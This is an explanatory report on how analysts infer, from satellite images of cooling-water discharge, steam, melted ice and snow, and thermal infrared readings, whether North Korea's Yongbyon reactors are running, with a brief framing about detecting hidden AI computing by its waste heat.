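# Inferring whether North Korea's Yongbyon reactors are running from their cooling water, steam and heat, and whether the method would find hidden AI computing

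## North Korea's two reactors and how their heat reaches the river

Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear complex, lies on the Kuryong River about 90 kilometres north of Pyongyang. It contains two reactors that appear to be running, a plant that separates plutonium from spent reactor fuel, and halls for enriching uranium. The older reactor, usually called the 5 MWe reactor, has long been the country's source of plutonium. The newer Experimental Light Water Reactor (ELWR) is larger, and outsiders know much less about it. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations-linked body that checks nuclear sites, left in April 2009 and have not returned.

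People outside the country have to work out from a distance whether the reactors are on. They mostly look for signs of waste heat, such as warm water entering the river, steam, melted ice and snow, and warm patches in satellite images. A reactor can't run for long without getting rid of heat, and neither can a large hall of AI computers, which turns nearly all its electricity into heat. Yongbyon is therefore some guide to whether anyone could find hidden AI computing.

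### The 5 MWe reactor

The reactor's name refers to its nominal electrical output of five megawatts. Its thermal power, the heat it produces, is four or five times larger. 38 North's *North Korea's Pursuit of an ELWR*, an imagery analysis from January 2024, gives 25 megawatts, and *Nuclear Safety Under Strain* (Shin, Bergner and colleagues, 2026) gives 20 to 25.

The design follows Britain's Calder Hall reactors of the 1950s. Graphite blocks slow the neutrons so that unenriched uranium can sustain a chain reaction. Carbon dioxide gas carries heat from the fuel to heat exchangers, where it boils water. The steam turns a turbine and then has to be cooled back into water. Shin and colleagues also report that the operators lowered the temperature of the gas leaving the core from about 350°C to about 300°C to reduce the risk of the fuel's metal cladding failing. The lower temperature makes the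 plant less efficient, so a larger share of the heat ends up as waste.

A cooling tower removed that waste heat until June 2008, when North Korea demolished the tower under a disarmament deal. The reactor restarted in August 2013 with a rearranged cooling system that needed no tower, according to the IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2022). 38 North's *Nuclear Safety Problems at North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Facility?* (2014) reports that this system needed more river water, and describes a new pipe that carried steam and hot water from the turbines straight into the Kuryong.

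### The ELWR

In November 2010 North Korean officials showed three visitors from Stanford University a building site at Yongbyon and said a light water reactor would be running there by 2012. One of the visitors, Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, called that date "much too optimistic" in *A Return Trip to North Korea’s Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (Hecker, 2010). The building looked finished from outside by 2013, but the IAEA dates the start of commissioning, when operators first start up and test a reactor, to October 2023.

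The officials described a pressurised water reactor with a thermal power of 100 megawatts, four times that of the neighbouring reactor. Its electrical output is usually given as 25 to 30 megawatts. Milonopoulos, Hecker and Carlin (2012), in *North Korea from 30,000 feet*, attribute that figure to the officials, while Shin and colleagues describe it as Hecker's own estimate from the thermal power and the usual efficiency of such plants. Either way, the figure depends on what the officials said in one conversation.

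In a reactor of this type the heat passes through three separate loops of water:

1. Water under high pressure circulates through the core, picks up heat and carries it to a steam generator. This water stays liquid.
2. In the steam generator the heat crosses a metal wall into a second body of water, which boils. The steam drives the turbine, condenses, and goes back to boil again.
3. Pumps draw in cold river water and push it through the condenser, where it takes the remaining heat out of the used steam. The river water then flows back to the Kuryong, warmer than before.

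The first two loops are closed and recirculate the same purified water, because, 38 North explains, impurities would corrode the equipment. Only the third loop is open to the river, and it is the only one useful for satellite monitoring. 38 North's *North Korea's Experimental Light Water Reactor* (2019) traced its pipes, trenches, pump houses and cisterns in pictures taken during their construction.

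All of this assumes that the reactor is what the officials said it was. Lewis and Schmerler note in *North Korea's ELWR Now Appears Operating* that nobody outside the country can verify the description, and that North Korean state media had not referred to an "experimental light water reactor" since 2012. Shin and colleagues mention reports that some European intelligence assessments considered a different machine, with water cooling and a graphite core, but they still treat the pressurised water design as the leading assessment. Either machine would have to put its heat somewhere, so the distinction matters much less for spotting a running reactor than for estimating how much heat and plutonium it should produce.

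The two reactors have separate pump houses but draw on the same reservoir, behind a dam across the river. The supply is fragile. 38 North reported in *North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Facility* (2014) that a sand dam the North Koreans built in March 2014 failed in two places within about two months. It warned that losing the river water could let heat build up dangerously in the core of the 5 MWe reactor.

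### One loop with several names

The original reports use inconsistent names for the cooling systems that carry river water. The 2014 analysis of the dam failure calls the 5 MWe reactor's system "secondary" and the ELWR's "primary" in the same sentence. 38 North's *North Korea’s Yongbyon Nuclear Research Center* (2018) calls the ELWR's system "secondary", and the IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2024) calls it "tertiary".

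Strictly, the river water is the tertiary coolant, after the fluid in the core and the steam. The label "secondary" probably comes from treating everything outside the reactor's own coolant as one system. There is another possible reason for the 5 MWe reactor. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Monitoring Activity at Yongbyon Nuclear Site* describes the river water as cooling the carbon dioxide gas, which would make the water the second fluid if no steam came between them. "Primary" seems to mean little more than "main".

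Both reactors take in cold river water and return it warmer, so the name "river cooling loop" fits both, however one counts the loops.

### How much water the heat needs

A power reactor has to shed heat for two reasons. First, its turbine can turn only part of the heat into electricity. That share is about a fifth at the 5 MWe reactor, going by its nominal figures, and 25 to 30 percent at the ELWR if the officials' description is right. The rest has to leave at the turbine's cold end, or the steam stops condensing and the turbine stops working. The second reason is safety. Fission heats the fuel for as long as the chain reaction runs, and if nothing carries that heat away, the fuel gets hotter until its cladding fails.

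The amount of water this takes follows from a simple balance:

heat = mass flow × 4.19 kJ/kg per °C × temperature rise

Heat is in kilowatts, mass flow is in kilograms of water per second, and 4.19 kilojoules is the energy that warms one kilogram of water by one degree Celsius. The temperature rise is how much hotter the water is coming out than going in.

Take the 5 MWe reactor at 25 megawatts, which is 25,000 kilowatts, and suppose that the water leaves 10°C warmer than it entered. Each kilogram then carries away 41.9 kilojoules. Dividing 25,000 by 41.9 gives 597 kilograms a second, or about 0.6 cubic metres. That would fill an Olympic swimming pool in about 70 minutes. (If the turbine is turning five of the 25 megawatts into electricity, the river gets only 20, and the flow drops to just under half a cubic metre a second.)

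Whether the turbine is running matters more for the ELWR. If the reactor runs at full power and sends 25 to 30 megawatts off site as electricity, the remaining 70 to 75 megawatts go into the river, which requires a flow of about 1.7 to 1.8 cubic metres a second at the same 10°C rise. If it runs at full power without generating electricity, all 100 megawatts go into the water and the required flow rises to about 2.4 cubic metres a second.

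The 10°C is an assumption, a plausible round number for this kind of cooling. It is not a measurement from Yongbyon, and the answer depends on it heavily:

| Heat going to the river | Flow at a 5°C rise | Flow at a 10°C rise | Flow at a 20°C rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 MWe reactor, 25 MW | 1.2 m³/s | 0.6 m³/s | 0.3 m³/s |
| ELWR making electricity, 70–75 MW | 3.3–3.6 m³/s | 1.7–1.8 m³/s | 0.8–0.9 m³/s |
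| ELWR making no electricity, 100 MW | 4.8 m³/s | 2.4 m³/s | 1.2 m³/s |

A flow of 1.2 cubic metres a second could carry away the small reactor's heat if the water warmed by 5°C, or the large reactor's if it warmed by 20°C. An analyst who can see how much water is coming out, but not how warm it is, therefore can't tell how much heat the reactor is making, or whether it is making any, because operators can run the pumps with a cold core.

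The warmth is also easiest to detect close to the pipe. If the Kuryong carried 10 cubic metres of water a second (a made-up figure, for scale), 25 megawatts of heat would warm the river by only 0.6°C once fully mixed.

### Heat after shutdown

Shutting a reactor down stops the chain reaction almost at once, but the fuel keeps producing heat because many of the fragments left by split uranium atoms are radioactive and go on decaying. Engineers call this decay heat. For a reactor that has been running steadily for two years, the Way–Wigner formula, a standard textbook approximation, gives decay heat of about 6 percent of full power one second after shutdown, 1 percent after an hour, 0.5 percent after a day and 0.25 percent after ten days.

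Half a percent of a 25-megawatt reactor's power is 125 kilowatts. Three litres of water a second, warming by 10°C, would remove that heat. If the operators left the pumps at full flow, the water would warm by only about 0.05°C.

A trickle from an outlet is therefore weak evidence that a reactor is running. 38 North's *North Korea’s Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2018) reports such a trickle from the 5 MWe reactor's older outfall pipe that summer, and interprets it as a sign of leftover heat in a reactor that was most likely off. The arithmetic is consistent with this, but a photograph of a small flow can't show whether the water was warm.

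### Why running time matters

The fissions that heat the fuel also release neutrons, some of which turn uranium into plutonium. Someone who knows how long a reactor ran, and at what power, can therefore estimate how much plutonium is in its fuel. 38 North estimates that the 5 MWe reactor produces up to 6 kilograms in a year of operation, approximately enough for one bomb, so even a few months of operation could produce a noticeable fraction of the plutonium needed for a weapon. The ELWR could add much more if North Korea ran it for that purpose. Lewis and Schmerler cite an estimate by Hecker of 10 to 15 kilograms a year, and one by David Albright, who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, of up to 20.

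### Who has been inside, and who watches now

IAEA inspections in North Korea began in May 1992. From November 1994 to December 2002 the agency kept inspectors at Yongbyon continuously, to monitor a freeze that North Korea had agreed with the United States. North Korea then told them to leave. They came back in July 2007 under a deal among six countries. North Korea ended all cooperation on 14 April 2009, and the inspectors left two days later.

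The IAEA's 2022 report also shows that the 5 MWe reactor was off throughout both of the inspectors' long stays. It ran from about January 2003 to July 2007 with one short break, which is almost exactly the period when the inspectors were away. The agency has had high-resolution commercial satellite images only since 2001, so no inspector has been at the reactor while it was running and those satellites were photographing it. The present river cooling loop is newer still, and no inspector has seen it working, while the ELWR has never been inspected at all.

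The IAEA said in its 2024 report that, without access, it "cannot confirm either the operational status or the configuration/design features of the facilities". The agency was still relying on satellite images and open sources in November 2026, according to ABC News' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026). Even so, governments act on the IAEA's findings, and a September 2026 EU statement refers to the "continued operation" of both reactors without that caveat.

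Several other groups publish their own analyses of Yongbyon. 38 North, a website run by the Stimson Center in Washington, has produced the longest public series on the site's cooling water. The Institute for Science and International Security, also in Washington, and Beyond Parallel, a Korea project at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), issue regular imagery updates. Lewis and Schmerler wrote their ELWR analysis as part of a group at the Middlebury Institute in California. South Korea's state nuclear-control institute, KINAC, also follows the site.

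The American and South Korean governments also have their own intelligence, but they tend to release conclusions and withhold the evidence. When the reactor restarted in 2013, for example, 38 North published its case first, based on a September image of hot water leaving a new drainpipe. The next month South Korea's intelligence chief told a parliamentary committee that the reactor was running, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea intel confirms North Korean nuclear reactor restart* (2013).

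The groups watching Yongbyon buy many of their pictures from the same few companies, so agreement among them may not be strong confirmation. Lewis and Schmerler worked from images by Planet, Maxar and Airbus, 38 North used the same three for its January 2024 analysis, and the IAEA buys commercial imagery too. If an outflow looks warm but isn't, several groups can easily make the same mistake.

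## Finding the cooling outlets and reading them in ordinary satellite photographs

Analysts can use the water running into the Kuryong River at Yongbyon only if they know which building it came from. The two reactors stand side by side on the same bank, and North Korea has rerouted their pipes more than once. Until 2007, the 5 MWe reactor was much easier to monitor because its heat left through a cooling tower, and anyone with a satellite photograph could look for the white plume on top.

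### The cooling tower

The tower was part of a closed loop. Water picked up heat in the turbine's condenser and flowed to the tower, where some of it evaporated into the passing air. This cooled the rest, which returned to the condenser. The vapour condensed into a visible plume of droplets when it met colder air.

*North Korean Nuclear Facilities After the Agreed Framework* (Braun, Hecker and colleagues, 2016) describes this loop and recounts a Stanford delegation's visit in January 2004. The site's director, Ri Hong Sop, pointed out the plume as the visitors walked past. In the control room, the dials showed 25 megawatts of heat, which is full power. Outsiders have rarely been able to check an external sign of operation against the reactor's instruments.

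The plume was also the clue in April 2005. Lewis (2005), in *Yongbyon Shut Down*, pointed to two satellite images, one from January with steam over the tower and one from April without. South Korea confirmed that the reactor was off. The missing steam did not show why, and officials disagreed about the reason. An official in Seoul blamed a temporary technical problem, while a North Korean diplomat said the operators were removing fuel to make bombs. Ri later told the Stanford group that the operators had unloaded the fuel at the end of March.

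Even the tower may have been misleading. By November 2006, satellite images seemed to show the reactor repeatedly switching on and off. When the Stanford visitors asked Ri about this, he denied it and said that power had dropped only for planned inspections and to remove a few damaged fuel rods. A plume fades quickly in warm or dry air, so it could easily have been missing from some pictures of a running reactor, though Ri may also have been hiding something.

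North Korea blew up the cooling tower on 27 June 2008. The Associated Press' *North Korea destroys reactor tower* (2008) reports that a single blast at the base brought down the 60-foot structure at 5:10 p.m. as journalists and diplomats watched. Under the disarmament deal, workers had already stripped out the tower's insides and cut the cooling loop outside the reactor.

### Moving the heat to the river

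For two years, only a circular foundation in a field marked the site of the destroyed cooling tower. When diggers arrived in September 2010, the Institute for Science and International Security's *What is North Korean Building in the Area of the Destroyed Cooling* raised the possibility of a replacement tower, but none appeared. North Korea announced in April 2013 that it would restart the reactor, and 38 North soon pointed out that it could do so without a tower by connecting the reactor to the pump house it was building for the ELWR. North Korea had already built a copy of the 5 MWe reactor in Syria that took its cooling water from a river, as 38 North's *North Korea Restarting Its 5 MW Reactor* (2013) explains.

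Evaporating a kilogram of water absorbs about 2,400 kilojoules, so a tower shedding 20 megawatts purely by evaporation would lose only about 8 litres a second. River cooling needs nearly 480 litres a second to remove the same heat if the water warms by 10°C. All of that river water has to be discharged, so the new system needed a sizeable outlet.

Analysts found the outlet because they saw the pipe before the soil covered it. Images in 38 North's *Update on Yongbyon* (2013) show a new ditch running from the east side of the reactor buildings towards the river. In mid-May the pipes were lying on the road next to it, and by 22 May they were in the ditch. 38 North predicted that the reactor would be ready by the end of August, and then watched the end of the pipe:

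- In late July there was no discharge. Floodwater had covered the end of the pipe and had only just receded.
- On 25 August there may have been a little water.
- On 31 August there was a small amount of foam at the outlet, and white steam was rising from the turbine building.
- On 19 September there was much more foam.

38 North's *More Evidence That North Korea Has Restarted Its 5 MWe Reactor* (2013) interprets this sequence as a test followed by full start-up. That interpretation is convincing more because of the order of events than because of any one picture.

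The same analysis describes the discharge as steam that had passed through the turbine and condensed. Braun and colleagues describe it as river water that passes through the condenser once. Their account is more plausible, because a power plant normally reuses its purified boiler water. The two accounts also imply very different flows, since a 25-megawatt reactor boils only about 10 litres of water a second, while its condenser needs hundreds of litres of river water a second.

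Nobody outside North Korea was sure where the 5 MWe reactor's cooling water came in. Braun and colleagues followed a trench from the ELWR's pump house through the old tower site and concluded that the reactor connected to it there. The Institute for Science and International Security believed in 2014 that a very long pipe brought water from a different pump house. The disagreement isn't very important, since the heat leaves through the outlet.

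The identification of the outlet is fairly secure. IAEA officials toured the turbine building in 1992, and 38 North matched the windows in a video of that visit to the building in satellite images. Stanford's visitors saw the reactor again between 2004 and 2008 and established which building housed the turbines, though the river outlet didn't exist yet. The large pipe that now runs from that building to the river clearly discharges cooling water.

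### Tracing the ELWR's pipes

Outsiders have visited the ELWR only while it was under construction, so analysts have to work out the layout of its pipes from photographs of open trenches.

Two outlets are now visible on the riverbank south of the pump house, roughly 150 to 200 metres from the reactor depending on where one measures from. The southern outlet releases much more water than the smaller northern one. It is about 35 metres further along the bank according to 38 North, or about 40 according to Lewis and Schmerler in *North Korea’s Experimental Light-Water Reactor (ELWR) is Possibly Operating*. Images from November 2012 show the trench for the small outlet, and one from 28 March 2013 shows the trench for the large outlet, starting at the south side of the turbine hall.

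A trench shows where a pipe goes, but not what flows through it or in which direction. The pump house has been the hardest part to interpret. Albright and Burkhard (2018), in *North Korea Continues Expanding Its Reactor Capability for Making Plutonium*, found discoloured water beside it in an image from 30 March 2018 but couldn't tell whether water was going in or coming out. A few months later, 38 North decided it was probably an outlet, largely because a similar building at the 5 MWe reactor seemed to be one. Ha, Hwang and Koh (2024), in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of Yongbyon Experimental Light Water Reactor (ELWR)*, studied more than 300 images for South Korea's KINAC and interpreted the pump house as an intake.

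| | 38 North, 2019 | 38 North, January 2024 | Ha and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump house | Main outlet for cooling water | No role given | Intake for river water |
| Small northern outlet | Not listed | Tests of auxiliary and emergency systems, or water from a new building nearby | Tests of auxiliary or emergency systems, or cooling of spent fuel |
| Large southern outlet | Secondary outlet, sharing its end with a wastewater pipe | Water from the turbine hall | Cooling water carrying the reactor's heat |

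The 2024 interpretations fit the layout better. The southern pipe starts at the turbine hall, which is where the condenser should be. It also reaches the river below the dam, so warm water leaving it can't drift back into the reservoir that supplies the reactors. That is how an engineer would want to arrange it. (The 5 MWe reactor's 2013 outlet was upstream of the intakes, which Braun and colleagues found odd.)

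Which structure analysts take to be the outlet affects whether they think the reactor is running. In 2019, 38 North saw months of steady discharge from what appears to be this same southern pipe. It judged that the ELWR was unlikely to be running, partly because no water was coming from the pump house, which it took to be the main outlet. If the pump house is an intake, the lack of discharge there was not evidence that the reactor was off. The conclusion was probably still right, since commissioning was about four years away.

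### Moving water and foam

Once analysts have matched an outlet to a reactor, the most direct sign that the reactor is running is water flowing from the outlet. The water traps air and turns white where it spills down the bank. This sign is available all year, unlike the winter signs. But Daily NK's *North Korea expands nuclear capabilities* notes that the foam is small and visible only when one enlarges the image.

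Foam is a sign of fast water, which may be hot or cold. A prominent patch appeared at the ELWR's southern outlet around 10 June 2013, ten years before that reactor started up. North Korea had just laid the pipe and was probably flushing it with river water. Analysts have sometimes treated foam as evidence of heat, and 38 North wrote of "hot foam" at the 5 MWe reactor in 2014.

Pump tests are the main alternative explanation for a discharge, especially at a new reactor. Operators run the cooling system until something leaks or breaks, repair it, and start again. 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2024) suggests that this is why the ELWR's outflow stopped and started for so long. Some of these tests also heat the water without any nuclear reaction, so even warm water doesn't quite prove that the reactor is running.

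The water may also come from something other than a reactor. A wastewater pipe from a support building ends at the same place as the ELWR's southern pipe. Between mid-2013 and early 2019, 38 North found liquid there in 15 of 115 images and attributed most of it to the wastewater. It changed its mind about the source when 21 images taken between 22 March and 30 June 2019 showed a much stronger flow. The water destroyed part of the riverbank road, which a trickle of wastewater would be unlikely to do.

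After workers rebuilt the road that July, possibly with a drain underneath, the images showed only a pool on the landward side, and 38 North could no longer tell whether water was reaching the river.

Something similar may have happened at the 5 MWe reactor in 2018. Steam and melted snow were visible there on 17 January. Images from 11, 17 and 25 February again showed steam, as well as open water in the river ice, but no water visibly leaving the pipe. 38 North's *North Korea’s Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (2018) concluded that the reactor was probably running and that North Korea had extended the pipe into the river, hiding the discharge. The longer pipe would help conceal whether the reactor was running, but it would also reduce erosion of the bank.

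That summer's images cast some doubt on the theory that the end of the outfall pipe was under the river. 38 North's *Infrastructure Improvements at North Korea’s Yongbyon Nuclear Research Facility* (2018) reports that a small flow was visible from the pipe on 21 June but had stopped by 30 June. 38 North also noticed a faint line in the river where water from a channel beside a new pump house seemed to be mixing with the current. It had taken this channel for an intake, but now decided that it was probably the new outlet, so anyone watching only the old pipe would probably have missed the discharge.

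The next restart showed how irregular the flow can be. On 25 August 2021, water was running from the 5 MWe reactor into a new outflow channel. 38 North's *North Korea’s Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* called this the first indication of operation since spring 2018 and noted that no steam was coming from the turbine building. The discharge continued until at least 9 September. An image from 1 October showed no discharge, but it was visible again the next day. A follow-up 38 North analysis from that autumn, also titled *North Korea’s Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*, says intermittent discharge is "not uncommon" when the reactor is running.

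### Steam

Steam over the turbine hall is hard to interpret. In normal operation the steam stays inside the pipes, so any that escapes has leaked, or the operators have released it.

The operators might release steam for opposite reasons. 38 North interpreted the steam of 31 August 2013 as a sign that the generators were about to start. When steam rose from the same building on 3 February 2014, 38 North suggested that the operators were relieving pressure before a shutdown. Both explanations are reasonable, but the steam looked much the same each time, so 38 North relied on other pictures from the surrounding days to interpret it.

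A reactor can also run without visible steam. Albright and Kelleher-Vergantini (2013), in *Increased Activity at the Yongbyon Nuclear Site*, saw water leaving the 5 MWe outlet in November and December 2013 but no steam over the building, and still judged that the reactor had restarted. Vapour forms a thick white cloud in cold air but may be nearly invisible in summer. 38 North gave this as a possible reason for the lack of visible steam in June 2018, along with the limited sharpness of the image.

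Heating is the main alternative explanation for steam. Albright and Kelleher-Vergantini also saw steam at a fuel-production building in December 2013, and said it could come from an industrial process or from heating the building. A turbine hall also needs heating in a North Korean winter, whether or not the turbines are running.

Steam over the outlet is better evidence because it comes from the water and depends little on how buildings are heated. Warm water evaporates into freezing air, and the vapour condenses just above the surface. Ha and colleagues saw this near the ELWR's large outlet in December 2023, together with melting snow and ice. The sign appears mostly in winter, and even then it can mislead. An unheated river can give off mist when the air is cold enough, and a pump that brings up water from under the ice exposes more water to that air. If the water downstream of the outlet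 is steaming but open water upstream of the reactors is not, the outlet is probably the cause.

### Open water in the ice

On 22 January 2017, most of the Kuryong River was frozen, except for a strip of open water that began at the 5 MWe reactor's outlet and ran downstream. 38 North concluded that the reactor was very likely operating. The strip was good evidence because it followed the path that warm water from the outlet would take.

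A running reactor produces plenty of heat to melt river ice. Melting a kilogram of ice takes 334 kilojoules, so 20 megawatts could melt about 60 kilograms a second, or some 5,200 tonnes a day. If the ice were 10 centimetres thick, that would clear about 56,000 square metres, the area of eight football pitches. The real figure would be much lower, because the river carries away a lot of the heat and more is lost to the air.

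But a reactor that has stopped could also open a hole in the ice. By the same arithmetic, the 125 kilowatts of decay heat left a day after shutdown could melt 350 square metres of 10-centimetre ice a day, and even a fraction of that area would show clearly in a sharp satellite image. 38 North declined to estimate the reactor's power from the 2017 strip because it didn't know how much water was coming out or how warm it was.

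A channel can also be free of ice for reasons other than heat. Moving water freezes slowly, so running the pumps may be enough to keep a channel open. Workers can also clear the ice. 38 North reported that they dredged the channel serving the reactor's cooling cisterns and cleared it of ice in December 2016, a few weeks before the strip appeared. An analyst who saw a picture of only that channel could have concluded that the reactor was already running, when the operators were still preparing to start it.

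Melted ice near the ELWR is also harder to interpret because the ELWR is downstream of the other reactor. 38 North's *Progress at North Korea's Experimental Light Water Reactor at Yongbyon* (2018) shows melted ice next to both reactors in an image from 11 February 2018, more than five years before the ELWR started up. The current had probably carried warm water from the other reactor past the ELWR.

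### Snow on the roofs

A warm building melts the snow on its roof from underneath. This sign works for only a few days after a snowfall, but unlike the others, it doesn't depend on finding the right pipe.

The best example is from February 2014. On the 9th, a few days after snowfall, the roofs of the 5 MWe reactor and nearby buildings were still white. In late 2013, with the reactor running, snow had melted completely from the same roofs. The February image also showed no foam at the outlet, for the first time since the restart, and the waterway by the discharge pond had frozen. 38 North concluded that the operators had shut the reactor down or reduced its power, perhaps to repair the water supply. The foam was back by the 13th. Comparing the same roofs at different times avoids some of the obvious problems, such as differences in insulation.

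Several signs agreed in the winter of 2018–19 too. Snow lay on most of the roofs at both reactors, and 38 North's *North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Facilities* (2019) reports no warm discharge or steam. 38 North judged that neither reactor was operating.

Bare roofs are weaker evidence than snowy ones. Heating melts snow, but so does sunshine, especially on dark roofs that face south, and wind or workers can also clear it. 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025) reports that part of the roof of Yongbyon's coal-fired thermal plant was clear in January 2025. Snow had also melted from the ELWR's turbine hall in winters before that reactor started. When Ha and colleagues found melted snow on the ELWR's roofs in December 2023, it had also melted from a support building that has no reactor.

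Snow on a reactor's roof is stronger evidence that the reactor is off, but the ELWR may be an exception. Its thick containment building may keep in enough heat for snow to settle on the dome even while the reactor is running.

Snow is most useful when it lets an analyst check several signs in one picture. On 5 December 2025, with snow on the ground, water was flowing from the 5 MWe reactor's outlet and steam was rising from its turbine building. At the ELWR, snow had melted around the discharge point and a little had melted on the turbine hall roof. *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea’s Yongbyon Site* (Burkhard and Bridges, 2025) concluded that both reactors were operating. At the 5 MWe reactor, a pump test could explain the water and building heating could explain the steam, but both would have to be happening at once. The evidence for the ELWR is a bit weaker because only a little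 snow had melted on the roof, but cold water is unlikely to have cleared the snow around the outlet.

### Sharp pictures and frequent pictures

The best commercial satellites photograph Yongbyon with pixels half a metre across or smaller, which is sharp enough to show foam, a pipe lying on a road, or which part of a roof is bare. But these satellites don't take a usable picture every day, because customers have to request many of the images and cloud ruins others. 38 North's 115 images from mid-2013 to early 2019 average about one every 18 days, and KINAC's collection averages about one every 16 days over 14 years.

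Planet, an American company, photographs most of the world's land almost daily with a large fleet of small satellites. Each pixel is about three metres across, so a patch of foam two metres wide may only slightly brighten a single pixel. The ELWR's outlets are about a dozen pixels apart, so an analyst can tell which one a large flow is coming from. In a Planet image from 26 April 2024, 38 North saw water leaving the ELWR outlet and none leaving the 5 MWe one.

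The two kinds of picture are best used together. A sharp image shows what a pale smudge on the riverbank is, and the daily images show when it appeared and whether it lasted. Lewis and Schmerler had 58 images of the ELWR over 73 days in autumn 2023, which is enough to rule out a long gap. A picture every two or three weeks would not be.

Many imaging satellites pass over in the late morning, so even daily pictures show the site only briefly, at about the same hour. None of them would show a discharge that runs only at night.

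### Why one picture without discharge proves little

The gap of 1 October 2021 lasted at most a few weeks and may have lasted only hours. Someone with only one image from that month could have reported that the reactor was off if the image was from 1 October, or running if it was from the next day.

Made-up numbers can illustrate how much a picture with no visible discharge should count. Suppose the reactor is equally likely to be running or stopped before any pictures are checked. Suppose also that a running reactor shows no discharge in one picture out of five, and that a stopped reactor never shows any. After one picture with no discharge, there is a 17 percent chance that the reactor is running. After three, the chance is below 1 percent, provided the pictures are independent of each other.

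The pictures often aren't independent. If the operators have moved the outlet or put it underwater, every picture will be blank for the same reason. If the example includes a one-in-ten chance of that, three blank pictures leave about a 10 percent chance that the reactor is running, and more pictures can never lower it below 9 percent. Analysts faced roughly this situation in February 2018, when repeated pictures showed no discharge but steam and open water suggested that the reactor was running.

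Combining evidence that fails for different reasons makes the inference more reliable. Hiding a discharge pipe, for example, doesn't stop heat from melting snow on a roof or warming the river. In autumn 2021, ordinary satellite photographs showed water leaving the 5 MWe reactor and probable steam from its turbine hall, but CSIS needed thermal infrared images to determine that the water was warm.

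## Measuring water and roof temperature from orbit

Every surface gives off infrared radiation, and gives off more as it gets warmer. A thermal sensor on a satellite measures that radiation, and analysts calculate the surface's temperature from it. Most studies of Yongbyon rely on free images from the American Landsat satellites. At the thermal wavelengths Landsat measures, water at 20°C is about 17 percent brighter than water at 10°C, though the two look the same in an ordinary photograph.

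The radiation comes from the top fraction of a millimetre of the water, so a sensor can detect a warm discharge only once it reaches the surface.

### From radiation to temperature

Each pixel of a Landsat thermal image starts out as a whole number. The US Geological Survey, or USGS, which distributes the images, publishes two formulas for turning that number into a temperature:

L = M × pixel value + A

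T = K2 / ln(K1 / L + 1)

The first equation gives the radiance L, the amount of radiation arriving from that patch of ground at the wavelengths the sensor detects. M and A are calibration figures that come with the image. The second equation is Planck's law, which relates a perfect emitter's radiation to its temperature, solved for the temperature T in kelvin. K1 and K2 are constants for each sensor and wavelength band.

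For the shorter-wavelength thermal band on Landsat 8, K1 is 774.89 and K2 is 1321.08. A pixel value of 21,700 corresponds to a radiance of 7.35, which gives a temperature of 283.1 kelvin, or 9.9°C. Around that temperature, an error of only about 1.7 percent in the radiance changes the result by one degree.

The result is called the brightness temperature. It would equal the surface's true temperature if the surface were a perfect emitter and there were no air between it and the satellite.

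A surface's emissivity is the fraction of thermal radiation it emits compared with a perfect emitter at the same temperature. It is about 0.99 for water and 0.95 for a typical concrete roof. Ignoring emissivity makes the water look about 0.6°C too cold and the roof about 3°C too cold, though reflected radiation from the sky offsets part of the error. The error is much larger for bare metal. A shiny metal roof may have an emissivity below 0.3, so most of the radiation the sensor receives from it is reflected from the cold sky.

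The air also changes the reading. Water vapour absorbs some of the radiation on its way up and adds radiation of its own. The full relation is:

L = t × [e × B(T) + (1 − e) × sky] + air

Here B(T) is the radiation of a perfect emitter at the surface's true temperature, e is the surface's emissivity, and t is the fraction of radiation that passes through the atmosphere. "Sky" is the radiation coming down onto the surface, and "air" is the radiation the atmosphere emits up to the satellite.

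If the air absorbs 10 percent of the radiation and is 10°C colder than the river, the river looks about 1°C colder than it is. The same air also shrinks temperature differences, so water 10°C warmer than its surroundings looks only 9°C warmer.

### Four ways to make the conversion

Ha, Jeong and Koh (2024), in *Assessing Yongbyon Reactor Operations Using Landsat Thermal Infrared Satellite Imagery*, compared four conversion methods for South Korea's KINAC:

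| Method | What it corrects for | Stated error |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness temperature | Nothing | ±6.0°C |
| Mono-window | Emissivity and air, using one band | ±2.41°C |
| Single-channel | Emissivity and air, using one band | ±1.31°C |
| Split-window | Emissivity and air, using two bands | ±1.10°C |

The one-band methods need outside information about the atmosphere, such as how much water vapour it holds. The split-window method gets some of this from the image itself, because water vapour absorbs more in the longer-wavelength band than in the shorter one.

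To see how this works, suppose the air is again 10°C colder than the river and absorbs 10 percent in the shorter band and 15 percent in the longer one. The two bands read 1.0°C and 1.5°C too low. The analyst doesn't know either of those errors, but can see that the bands disagree by 0.5°C. Adding twice the disagreement to the shorter band's reading gives the right temperature. (The "twice" depends on how strongly each band absorbs, which researchers estimate in advance from models of the atmosphere.)

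USGS also publishes ready-made surface temperatures, so analysts don't have to do these calculations themselves. USGS derives them with a single-channel method, according to Piksel's *Surface Temperature Satellite Data*, a guide from Indonesia's mapping agency.

Ha and colleagues took the stated errors from earlier publications about each method. Nobody has checked them against a thermometer in the Kuryong, so the real errors at Yongbyon could be larger.

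### When a pixel is bigger than the warm water

The size of the pixels is often a bigger problem than the conversion. A pixel in a Landsat 8 thermal image covers about 100 by 100 metres, and the sensor averages everything inside it. If warm water fills only part of the pixel, then roughly:

rise in the reading = share of the pixel filled × how much warmer the water is

A strip of water 10 metres wide and 100 metres long covers a tenth of the pixel's 10,000 square metres. If the strip is 10°C warmer than everything around it, the pixel's reading rises by only about 1°C. If it falls across the boundary between two pixels, each reading rises by less.

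A small temperature rise in a pixel can therefore come from a small patch of much warmer water. A 1°C rise could mean that the whole pixel is 1°C warmer than the river, or that a tenth of it is 10°C warmer.

The table shows how the same 1,000 square metres of warm water would affect each instrument that analysts have used at Yongbyon, if as much of it as possible fell in one pixel:

| Instrument | Thermal pixel | Rise in the reading | Revisit time | Day or night | Status in December 2026 |
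|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat 7 | 60 m | 2.8°C | 16 days | Mostly day | Retired |
| Landsat 8 and 9 | 100 m | 1.0°C | 8 days together, 16 each | Mostly day | Working |
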